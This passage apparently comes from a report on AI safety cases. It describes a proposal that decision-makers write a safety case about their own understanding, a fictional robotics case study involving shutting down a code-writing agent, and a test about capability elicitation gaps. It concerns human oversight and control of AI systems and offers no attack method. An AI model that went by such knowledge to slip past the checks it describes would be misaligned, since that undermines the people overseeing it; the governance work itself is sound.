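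Managers can also approve a graph they do not understand. Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system, but that this is less certain now because developers work under time pressure and AI can write coherent documents. Their August 2026 proposal would have each decision-maker write a small safety case about their own understanding, with the top claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". It would cover the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the choice of how to frame that decision. The decision-maker would have to show that they can explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise each of these. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

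Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Using the method led them to change the safety argument, the system and the decision itself. One doubt they considered was that robots the company had already sold might contain faulty code, in which case shutting down the agent would no longer help. They also noted that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying AI model, which developers do not currently provide.

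A test of prediction for M could consist of asking the manager who will approve the release what happens to the top claim if users turn out to be better than the testers at drawing out M's abilities. A manager who answers that the safeguards would still prevent harm has missed the shared assumption. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this general kind but have not yet tried them on anyone.
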